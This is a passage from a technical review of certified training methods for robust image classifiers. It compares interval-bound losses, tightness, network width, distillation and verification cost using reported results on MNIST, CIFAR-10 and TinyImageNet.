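| CC-IBP | L((1 − α)a + αb) | α: share of IBP, from 0 to 1 |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α)L(a) + αL(b) | α: as for CC-IBP |

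COLT, which Balunović and Vechev introduced in 2020, uses the DeepZ relaxation instead of interval bounds to enclose the values a hidden layer can take, then attacks the remaining layers from inside that region. TAPS does much the same with an IBP box, but runs a separate attack for each incorrect class. The enclosure includes hidden values that no input produces, which makes the loss too high, while the attack may miss the worst values in the enclosure, which makes the loss too low. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues explain that these errors partly cancel.

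IBP-R adds a penalty on the area of the network's relaxations to an adversarial loss. Under the triangle relaxation, an unstable neuron with interval [l, u] has area −lu/2, and a stable neuron has area zero. In the three-neuron network from the first worked example, z₂ has interval [−0.1, 0.3] and area 0.015. Raising its bias shrinks this area to zero sooner than lowering it does, so the penalty on its own pushes the neuron towards being always on, whereas a pure IBP loss pushes it towards being always off.

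SABR applies IBP to a small part of the input box. Müller and colleagues first run a PGD attack, then move the point it finds towards the original image just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the full box. In the example, the attack finds the corner (0.7, 0.3), where the margin is 0.1. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.04 and centre (0.66, 0.34). IBP gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.02 for the small box and −0.1 for the full box.

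CC-IBP with α = 0.4 also gives a margin of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.02, and a loss of 0.683. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses instead of the two margins and gives a loss of 0.684. Because the cross-entropy is convex, MTL-IBP's loss is never below CC-IBP's for the same α. TAPS doesn't help on a network this shallow. Its attack searches the box of hidden values, which already contains the impossible combination of h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.3, so the margin is −0.1 again.

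SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the network is simple. In trained networks, Müller and colleagues found more inactive neurons than active ones, and they proved that in this case the average interval radius after a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the radius before it. For example, a neuron centred at −1 with radius 2 has the output interval [0, 1]. Halving the radius makes the interval before the ReLU [−2, 0], so the output interval has zero width. Shrinking the box by a factor of λ therefore reduces the pressure on the bounds by a larger proportion than it reduces the box's radius.

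De Palma calls a loss expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously, and without decreasing, from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are all expressive. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the usual versions of SABR and MTL-IBP also include changes that are not in their formulas. SABR shrinks the interval after every ReLU by a constant factor, and MTL-IBP runs its attack over a larger radius than the one used later for certification.

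Even a small α can put strong pressure on loose bounds. If the true margin can vary by 0.5 and the tightness τ is 0.001, the IBP radius is 500. The IBP loss on an uncertified image is roughly the radius minus the margin, so α = 0.01 adds about 5 to the loss, more than a typical cross-entropy.

### Tightness and accuracy on a four-layer network

Mao and colleagues (2023) measured τ in CIFAR-10 networks with the four-layer architecture used in the COLT and IBP-R papers. Accuracies are percentages, and an asterisk marks those they took from earlier papers.

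| Training | ε | τ | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4* | 60.7* |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2* | 62.0* |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7* | 26.7* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4* | 27.9* |
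| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises, which Mao and colleagues take as evidence that tightness reduces accuracy. At 2/255 the sizes of the changes fit that reading fairly well, since natural accuracy falls by 5.6 points from PGD to SABR and by another 12.6 from SABR to IBP, the step where τ rises most.

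At 8/255, restrictions on the signs of the weights explain the accuracy results poorly. Natural accuracy drops by 17.6 points from PGD to COLT, about two thirds of the whole fall from PGD to IBP, while τ rises only from 0.007 to 0.057. A network with such a low τ still has a great deal of sign conflict, so these restrictions cannot explain most of that drop. From IBP-R to SABR, τ rises from 0.124 to 0.950, but natural accuracy falls by just 3.2 points. From SABR to IBP, accuracy falls another 6.0 points although τ barely changes.

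The comparison is imperfect because the COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from other training pipelines and verifiers, and because COLT's DeepZ regions may restrict a network in ways that τ does not measure. The SABR and IBP networks come from the same experiments, so the 6.0-point difference between them is more reliable than the comparisons with COLT.

The ranking of the networks by certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, COLT and IBP-R, which have the loosest bounds of the networks with certified figures, do best, and IBP is at least 9.4 points behind them. At 8/255, SABR and IBP are at least three points ahead of both COLT and IBP-R. On this architecture at least, weak bound pressure therefore improves certified accuracy at the small radius and reduces it at the large one.

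### Changing the size of the propagated box

SABR allows a more direct test, because λ changes the bound pressure while the perturbation radius, architecture and attack stay the same. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a range of λ. Reducing λ from 1, which is plain IBP, shrank the boxes, sharply reduced τ, and raised both natural and certified accuracy. Both accuracies kept rising until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5.

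The same trend appeared with STAPS, which combines SABR's small box with TAPS's split of the network. Using the attack for more of the ReLU layers lowered τ and raised both accuracies. The trend was weaker than with SABR, partly because the tightest version of STAPS is SABR rather than IBP.

Another experiment on the three-layer CNN3 varied ε for three values of λ. Tightness depended mainly on the product λε, the radius of the box that training propagates. Training with λ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255 and training with λ = 0.4 at ε = 2/255 both propagate boxes of radius 0.8/255, so the two networks should have similar tightness, although ε is four times as large for the first. On MNIST the pattern held except at radii above 0.2, and smaller values of ε gave slightly higher tightness for the same box.

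Under plain IBP, a larger ε both makes the robustness task harder and enlarges the propagated box, so it was unclear from the earlier evidence which one raised τ. The SABR runs show that the larger box is mostly responsible. High tightness comes from the training loss, and a network can learn to resist a given perturbation without it.

### Why large radii still need tight bounds

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with tightness (τ) across their retuned methods. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, methods with higher certified accuracy always had lower τ, and the best networks had τ close to zero. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence because certified accuracy ranges from 56.0% to 64.4%. On MNIST it ranges only from 98.2% to 98.5%, and differences that small could come from random variation between runs.

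In CTBENCH, the best τ at 2/255 is well below 0.5, the value at which the λ sweep stopped improving. The useful tightness therefore depends on how a method weakens the bound pressure, so no single τ is right for a given radius.

At the large radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the relation between tightness and certified accuracy was unclear. Networks with similar tightness differed considerably in certified accuracy, and the best one was not always the loosest. All the networks were much tighter than at the small radii. Mao and colleagues conclude that carelessly reducing the bound pressure can lower certified accuracy when the radius is large.

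Verification explains part of this. If a margin can truly fall by 0.1 within the box, IBP can certify the image when the margin at its centre exceeds 0.1/τ. This threshold is 0.1 for τ = 1, 1 for τ = 0.1 and 100 for τ = 0.001. A complete verifier can make up for some looseness, but each neuron it splits can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and loosens each relaxation, so the verifier runs out of time unless training has already tightened the bounds.

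In a small experiment on CNN3, Mao and colleagues found that the tightness from IBP-based training lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255). It raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above, where the gain in provability outweighed the loss of natural accuracy. The standard small radius, 2/255, lies between these two values, and the turning point may differ on larger networks.

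Easing the bound at the large radius also brings little real robustness, so verification does not explain everything. True robust accuracy lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, and in CTBENCH these limits are close enough to be informative. The next table compares plain IBP with MTL-IBP. The second column gives the share of the gap in natural accuracy between IBP and PGD that MTL-IBP recovers.

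| Setting | Natural deficit recovered | Robust accuracy, IBP (%) | Robust accuracy, MTL-IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53% | 55.99–56.10 | 64.41–67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 19% | 35.28–35.48 | 35.41–36.02 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46% | 19.82–19.84 | 27.73–28.49 |

At the two small radii, MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy is at least 7.9 points higher than IBP's, regardless of the verifier. At 8/255, it is at most 0.74 points higher, although natural accuracy is 5.8 points higher. Weaker bound pressure at that radius mainly adds images that the network classifies correctly only when they are unperturbed.

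Methods with different bound pressure also fail on many of the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified-training methods on the 10,000 MNIST test images. At ε = 0.3, each method failed to certify between 605 and 636 images, and all six failed on the same 452. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would round to zero. Changing the loss therefore affects only a minority of the failures. The shared failures may be images that are hard for any robust classifier, since PGD and EDAC also fail under attack on about 500 to 600 images.

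### Teachers without bound pressure

The two distillation methods mentioned in the first section keep an IBP term but also distill from an adversarially trained CNN7. This teacher's training loss had no interval-bound term, so its internal features and predictions show what the architecture can do without bound pressure.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. Let tᵢ be a feature of the teacher on the unperturbed image, taken just before the last affine layer. The student's corresponding feature has IBP limits, and CC-Dist mixes each limit with the feature's value at the attack point, using the same α as CC-IBP. If the mixed limits are pᵢ and qᵢ, the full loss is

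L((1 − α)a + αb) + β Σ max((pᵢ − tᵢ)², (qᵢ − tᵢ)²),

where β is 5 divided by the number of features. The maximum penalises whichever limit is further from the teacher. With a teacher feature of 0.5 and mixed limits of 0.2 and 0.9, for instance, the penalty is 0.16. A student feature that is zero over the whole box would incur 0.25, so switching off a neuron that the teacher uses now has a direct cost.

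Melis and colleagues work with output probabilities. Their AD-CERT loss is

(1 − α) KL(P(x) ‖ Q(x′)) + αL(b),

where P(x) is the teacher's distribution over the classes on the unperturbed image, Q(x′) is the student's on the attacked one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree. They show that the KL term gives the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Ordinary labels reward ever larger margins, but the teacher sets a finite target. If it assigns 90% to cat and 5% to dog, the KL term is lowest when the student's margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9.

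The table gives the gains over MTL-IBP in percentage points, natural / certified. MTL-Dist is MTL-IBP with De Palma's distillation term added.

| Method | Source of MTL-IBP figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | De Palma | +1.72 / +1.22 | +0.96 / −0.01 | +2.66 / +1.24 |
| MTL-Dist | De Palma | +1.82 / +0.88 | +0.64 / −0.11 | +2.65 / +0.89 |
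| AD-CERT | CTBENCH | +0.39 / +0.67 | −0.59 / +0.43 | +4.09 / +0.46 |

De Palma's comparisons are more reliable because he trained and verified the baselines himself and averaged four to six runs. MTL-Dist's gains exceed the uncertainty between runs at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but not at 8/255. Melis and colleagues took their MTL-IBP figures from CTBENCH, which used a different verifier. At 2/255, that verifier left 3.3% of the test images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked, so a stronger verifier alone could account for AD-CERT's 0.67-point gain in certified accuracy.

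Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist in one library with the same teacher. AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, and CC-Dist certified 59.80%. In De Palma's experiments, however, CC-Dist averaged 64.43%. Its accuracy under attack was nearly the same in both papers, 69.97% and 70.62%, so most of the difference in its certified accuracy came from images that withstood the attack but could not be certified. Melis and colleagues used AD-CERT's settings for every method, and they acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap between the methods.

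On TinyImageNet, De Palma's student comes within 3.4 points of its teacher in natural accuracy and within 1.9 points in accuracy under attack. At this small radius, a verifier can certify the adversarially trained teacher on 17.4% of the first 500 test images, compared with 32.6% for the student. Most of the accuracy gap between adversarial and bound-based training is also gone at this radius.

Neither paper's main results include tightness or neuron utilisation, so they do not show directly whether a teacher helps the student use more of its neurons or a wider range of weights. De Palma's experiments with β at 2/255 provide some indirect evidence. Natural and adversarial accuracy rose steadily as the teacher's influence grew. Certified accuracy rose and then fell, and began to fall sooner when he certified with IBP and CROWN alone than with a complete verifier. Strong guidance from the teacher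 therefore seems to loosen the bounds, as one would expect if they restricted the student less.

De Palma reports that normally trained teachers gave worse results than adversarially trained ones, even though normally trained networks have higher natural accuracy. The students evidently benefit from features that are already robust.

### Single settings and whole trade-off curves

Every loss in this family has at least one hyperparameter that trades certified accuracy for natural accuracy, so comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. The 2026 study by Kaulen and colleagues compares Pareto fronts instead. A setting belongs to a method's Pareto front if no other setting improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other.

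They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. The search covered learning rates, warm-up lengths, weight penalties, attack settings, the radius used in training, and each method's own trade-off parameter. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, it also included the option of keeping part of the ordinary loss on unperturbed images, another way to weaken the bound pressure. They ran each search from three random seeds and merged the results.

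No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where natural accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that recent progress has been smaller than the original papers claimed, especially at larger radii. Part of the apparent benefit of better losses came from better tuning.

At 2/255, their tuned SABR network, trained without a teacher, is within half a percentage point of De Palma's distilled CC-Dist network on both natural and certified accuracy, a gap they regard as insignificant. Distillation did improve De Palma's own baselines, but careful tuning of an older method achieves almost the same accuracy.

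What researchers tune for can matter just as much. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has 35.97% natural and 27.73% certified accuracy in CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone. In De Palma's experiments, it has 41.20% and 26.37%. Neither result is better on both measures, but compared with CTBENCH's plain IBP network, easing the bound appears to restore 9 points of natural accuracy in the first case and 14 in the second. AD-CERT's apparent 4-point gain in natural accuracy over MTL-IBP on this dataset disappears when De Palma's result is used for the comparison, although AD-CERT still certifies 1.8 points more.

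The search itself may be biased against networks with loose bounds. Complete verification takes too long to run on every candidate, so Kaulen and colleagues used certified accuracy from a quick, incomplete verifier instead. This undervalues networks with loose bounds that only a complete verifier can certify. If the search missed some of these, the true fronts may extend further towards low tightness than the published ones.

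### Interval losses as a defence against attacks

An interval term can improve empirical robustness, rather than reduce it, where basic adversarial training falls short of what the architecture allows. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CTBENCH reports adversarial accuracy of 94.30% for plain IBP and 93.83% for PGD training. In the same setting, Melis and colleagues found 94.64% for an AD-CERT student and 93.83% for its PGD-trained teacher.

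Bound pressure may make attacks easier to run during training. Networks from certified training have few unstable neurons, so the loss is smoother within each box. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues note that a weak single-step attack works about as well as a strong one in certified training, and they link this to the smoother loss.

The advantage disappears against EDAC, a stronger adversarial baseline. EDAC reaches 95.02% in the same MNIST setting and is well ahead of all the certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

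Experiments by Melis and colleagues show how much the IBP term lowers accuracy when the adversarial part of the loss already works well. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student trained without the IBP term has 88.64% natural and 73.62% adversarial accuracy, which makes it slightly more robust than its teacher. Adding the term lowers these figures to 79.21% and 68.39%, losses of 9.4 and 5.2 points, but makes an otherwise almost uncertifiable kind of network provably robust on 65% of images. At 8/255 the corresponding losses are about 23 and 5 points, although the two students there had different teachers.

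### Whether regained accuracy means regained capacity

Easing the bound weakens the pressure that switches neurons off and restricts weights, and it also makes the loss a less pessimistic estimate of the true worst case. The second change can make the network more accurate even if the set of functions it can compute stays the same.

The feature from the discussion of small weights adds 0.2 to the margin and 0.3 to the IBP radius, so IBP training does better without it. But if the worst perturbation reduces its contribution by only 0.1, the feature still adds 0.1 under attack. The network can represent the feature at any α, but its contribution under CC-IBP is 0.1 − 0.2α, so training will keep it whenever α is below 0.5.

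This also applies to the gains at small radii, where natural and robust accuracy rose together. Because both rose, the gains cannot be a simple exchange of robustness for natural accuracy. They do not show that capacity was the cause, however, because a pessimistic loss discards features that would have improved both.

Continuing to train an IBP network with an eased loss would help separate the two explanations. If the network caught up with one trained on the eased loss from the start, given the same number of epochs and a comparable learning rate, the IBP loss must have left capacity unused but still available. If it stayed behind, IBP training would have done lasting damage, such as leaving neurons dead on every training image.

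In the four-layer networks at 8/255, SABR's natural accuracy was 6.0 points above IBP's, but tightness τ fell only from 0.977 to 0.950, which gives little sign that the weights were less constrained. Part of the accuracy gain could still come from neurons that SABR left active, because τ does not measure how many neurons a network uses.

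## Whether larger networks restore accuracy

If a bound-based loss makes part of a network unusable, a larger network should recover some of the lost accuracy. Even if training switches off the same share of neurons, more neurons stay on in a larger network. Conflicts between signs should also ease, because separate neurons in a wide layer can handle tasks that must share neurons in a narrow one.

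### Depth and width in IBP training

In their 2023 analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues varied the size of CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2/255. They measured fit as the share of training images that IBP certifies. Using training images excludes generalisation from the comparison. IBP is also a fair test of networks trained on its own bounds. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues certified 54.22% of test images for an IBP-trained CNN7 with IBP alone and only 55.99% with a complete verifier.

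As depth rose from 3 to 13 layers, fit peaked at 7 and then fell, while tightness τ dropped quickly up to 7 layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues conclude that the deepest networks are more heavily regularised. Bounds at initialisation loosen exponentially with depth, so training has to restrict a deep network more to tighten them.

A lack of capacity cannot explain why fit falls after 7 layers. A ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged, so an extra layer can copy its input without widening any interval. If the extra layers are wide enough, a 13-layer network can therefore have the same outputs and IBP bounds as any 7-layer network. Unless the deeper networks reached a lower loss while certifying fewer images, the optimiser must have failed to find better weights.

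Widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width, by contrast, kept improving fit, with diminishing returns, and gradually reduced tightness. Both explanations of the accuracy shortfall predict this, because wider layers have more usable neurons and also make optimisation easier. The convergence proof by Wang, Shi and colleagues holds only for sufficiently wide networks.

### Test accuracy of wider networks

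Mao and colleagues also trained wider versions of CNN7 and certified them with a complete verifier. These networks were four times the standard width on MNIST and twice on the other datasets. The table gives natural / certified accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | Training | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.83 / 98.10 | 98.86 / 98.23 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.99 / 98.20 | 98.99 / 98.32 |
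| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44 / 93.26 | 97.66 / 93.35 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.82 / 93.38 | 98.48 / 93.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 / 55.85 | 68.06 / 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 / 60.87 | 80.46 / 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 79.89 / 63.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 / 34.17 | 47.83 / 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 / 34.12 | 51.56 / 34.95 |
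| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33 / 19.46 | 25.40 / 19.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63 / 21.21 | 28.97 / 21.36 |

Wider networks had higher certified accuracy in ten of Mao and colleagues' eleven comparisons. The exception was IBP at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width improves certified accuracy in all settings. If width made no difference, ten or more rises out of eleven would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so width probably helps a little.

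Most of the individual gains are too small to interpret. When Mao and colleagues repeated IBP training with three random seeds for CTBENCH, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points at radius 2/255 and 0.28 points at 8/255. IBP's gain of 0.33 points at 2/255 and its loss of 0.19 points at 8/255 are both smaller than one standard deviation.

At 2/255, the methods that rely less on interval bounds gained more from wider networks. Doubling the width added 1.16 points of certified accuracy for IBP-R, 0.44 for SABR and 0.33 for IBP. Natural accuracy rose by 2.03, 0.65 and 0.13 points, respectively. If IBP networks mainly lacked working neurons, IBP should have gained the most. The ranking suggests instead that IBP training makes poor use of extra neurons, though it is based on only one comparison for each method.

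Networks much smaller than CNN7 do benefit from more neurons. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train fully connected MNIST networks with six hidden layers at ε = 0.1. Certified accuracy rose from 67.71% with 100 neurons per layer to 73.77% with 200 and 79.89% with 400. Natural accuracy rose from 85.70% to 90.31%, and tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. These networks lacked capacity, since an IBP-trained CNN7 certifies over 98% of images in the same setting. CNN7 may already be large enough that size is no longer the main limit on its accuracy.

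A comparison of individual images also suggests diminishing returns. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao and colleagues failed to certify 771 of the 10,000 test images with an IBP-trained CNN5 and 620 with the larger CNN7. Both networks failed on the same 526 images, about 85% of CNN7's failures. If the failures were independent, the overlap would be about 48 images. CNN7 certified 245 images that CNN5 could not, but failed on 94 that CNN5 certified.

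### Width compared with the accuracy shortfall

The gains from width are small compared with the gap to adversarial training. The PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH has 88.67% natural accuracy at 2/255. Doubling the width reduces SABR's deficit from 9.4 to 8.8 points and leaves IBP's almost unchanged at 20.6 points. Even if every doubling helped as much as the first, SABR would need about 15 to close the gap. IBP-R would need about five, which means a network 32 times as wide.

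This comparison probably favors the wider networks, because the PGD network has the standard width and might also improve with size. Mao and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that wider adversarially trained networks have higher natural accuracy but are less stable under perturbation. A fair test of capacity would widen both the adversarial and certified networks and check whether the gap between them shrinks.

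Better tuning of standard-width networks has improved accuracy at least as much as extra width. For SABR at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues report that tuning raised both natural and certified accuracy by more than one point over earlier published results, whereas doubling the width of every layer, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, added only 0.65 and 0.44 points. At 8/255, the standard-width IBP network in CTBENCH certifies 35.28% of images, 1.3 points more than the double-width one.

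Mao and colleagues defend the gains from width as similar in size to several years of progress in training methods. They cite MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the published certified accuracy was about 93.0% for CROWN-IBP and 93.6% for the much newer MTL-IBP. In CTBENCH, however, both methods reached 93.90% at standard width. Tuning and corrected code had removed the difference, so it is a poor standard for judging the benefit of width.

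### Why boxes need wider layers than points

Mao and colleagues use a theorem about linear bottlenecks to explain why width matters. Suppose each image has d pixel values, but all images lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, so k numbers can describe any image. A layer of k neurons can compute those numbers, and the next layer can rebuild the image exactly. But an attacker can change all d values separately, and the perturbed image will usually lie outside the subspace.

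The theorem gives the size of the box around the rebuilt image when the subspace has a random orientation. The average IBP radius is

kε(1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd)),

which approaches 2kε/π as d grows. For fixed k, the average radius of the smallest possible box approaches

(2ε/√π) Γ((k + 1)/2) / Γ(k/2) ≈ ε√(2k/π).

The radius of the IBP box therefore grows in proportion to k, and that of the smallest box grows roughly as √k. With k = 100, the radii are about 64ε and 8ε. One hundred neurons can encode every unperturbed image without loss, but a perturbation of 2/255 can change a rebuilt pixel by about 16/255, and the IBP bound on that change is about 127/255, half the brightness scale. A layer with d neurons can copy each pixel instead, which keeps both radii at ε.

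A case with four inputs shows where the growth comes from. Suppose the data always satisfy x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃. Any three values determine the fourth, so three neurons are enough:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2

h₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2

h₃ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2

The next layer can recover x₁ as (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/2. When each input can vary by ε, each hidden neuron has a radius of 2ε, so IBP gives the recovered value a radius of 3ε. In terms of the inputs, the recovered value is (3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/4, so its true radius is 1.5ε. Four neurons can rebuild these data exactly and keep all four radii at ε by copying the inputs, but no three linear neurons can do both.

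The theorem gives only limited support to the width experiments. It sets the width of the layer equal to the dimension of the data, so it does not describe the effect of widening a layer while the data stay the same. Mao and colleagues also state that even the smallest box needs a width of at least d to pass through unchanged, but this is not true of all data. For example, if x₁ always equals x₂ and x₃ always equals x₄, two neurons that average these pairs keep every radius at ε. A classifier also does not have to reconstruct its input, so it can discard any detail that does not help to separate the classes.

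### Overfitting and its remedies

The networks that Mao and colleagues trained for CTBENCH with published settings often overfitted, although a network that lacks capacity should struggle to fit its training data. The researchers therefore tuned an L1 penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched. For methods such as MTL-IBP, whose training provides no measure for choosing the best version of the network, they also averaged the weights from several points in training (stochastic weight averaging). They do not report how much averaging helped on its own.

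The penalties they chose give a rough idea of where overfitting was worst. The table lists them in millionths.

| Setting | PGD | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

In every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best penalty for PGD was at least five times as large as for IBP, which suggests that the IBP loss already limits overfitting. At 8/255, all the certified-training methods did best with no penalty. If training and test performance matched there too, IBP certified only about 35% of its training images, which would be severe underfitting. More capacity should help most in that setting, but doubling the width did not improve IBP's certified accuracy. Either the network would have to be far larger,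 or training does not use the capacity the network already has.

Training at a larger radius than the test radius can also improve certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues got their best SABR result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by training at 3/255. Kaulen and colleagues found that a larger training radius increased IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. The larger radius leaves a safety margin for test images that are slightly harder than the training images. If the only problem were that the network could not fit the original task, training on a harder one should not help, so poor generalisation also seems to limit certified accuracy, even at 8/255.

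### How a network can overfit and still lack capacity

A network can overfit and lack capacity at the same time. Suppose IBP certifies 70% of the training images and 56% of the test images. The 14-point difference is overfitting. But the network also fits the bound-based objective poorly, since 30% of the training images remain uncertified, perhaps because it lacks capacity. Even when a network classifies nearly all its unperturbed training images correctly, IBP may certify few of them.

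A simplified example shows how the IBP loss could cause both problems at once. The feature from the discussion of small weights adds 0.2 to the margin on every image but 0.3 to the radius, so IBP training discards it, although it would help to classify new images. Another feature responds only to a pattern in ten training images. On those images it adds 0.5 to the margin and 0.3 to the radius, which raises the certified margin by 0.2. On all other images its neuron is inactive and adds nothing to the radius, so training keeps this feature even though it only memorises ten images.

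A wider network has room for more detectors of this kind, so its fit to the training set could keep rising while its test accuracy barely changed. The width experiments show a similar pattern, but Mao and colleagues measured training fit up to 16 times the standard width and CIFAR-10 test accuracy only up to twice. They also did not examine what the extra neurons learned, so the larger networks may instead have improved in ways that carry over to new images.

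An L1 penalty can reduce memorisation without giving the network more capacity. It might suppress the ten-image detector, but the general feature is still not worth keeping because it adds more to the radius than to the margin. A smaller SABR box or a tighter relaxation could change that by reducing the width the feature adds.

### When extra training data should help

Extra images, whether collected or generated by another model, should help most where a network fits its training set much better than its test set. In a larger training set, a detector for ten particular images is less useful relative to general features. Extra data cannot help a network fit images that are beyond its capacity. More data should therefore help certified training more on TinyImageNet and at small radii than on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

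In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues randomly cropped and mirrored the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images during training, but left MNIST unchanged. They suggest that more varied changes to the training images might make networks less sensitive to shifts in brightness and contrast, though they might also lower certified accuracy. Such a drop would be consistent with a lack of capacity, since a network with limited capacity would have to fit a wider range of images.

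Kaulen and colleagues found worse trade-offs when they tuned on a validation set, perhaps partly because the training set was smaller. They held back 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation. If they trained the final networks on only the remaining 40,000 images, those networks had less data than the networks tuned on the test set.

Training the same architecture on different amounts of data would separate these effects, if each network trained for the same number of steps. If more data raised certified accuracy on test images, the architecture could already represent a better classifier. If more data lowered certified accuracy on the training images without changing test accuracy, limited capacity or poor optimisation would be the more likely cause. Repeating the experiment with a wider network would help to distinguish those two causes, but only roughly, since width affects both.

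### The cost of testing larger networks

The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (cited here as *Position*, 2025) argues that bound-based methods take too much time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. For plain IBP, certification is a bigger obstacle than training. Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 in about 3.3 hours with IBP and 7.8 hours with PGD. Certifying the IBP network took 36 hours, and certifying the MTL-IBP network took 75 hours.

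The more accurate networks are also harder to certify without a complete verifier. IBP alone certifies almost as many images as a complete verifier on the IBP-trained network, but on the MTL-IBP network it certifies only 0.62%, while the complete verifier certifies 64.41%. Complete verification time can grow exponentially with network size, so large networks are hardest to test when they are trained with the methods that seem most likely to benefit from extra width.

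Shorter time limits would make such tests faster. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and found the same Pareto fronts. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. A larger network might need more time per image, but a short limit would still be enough to detect a gain of several points.
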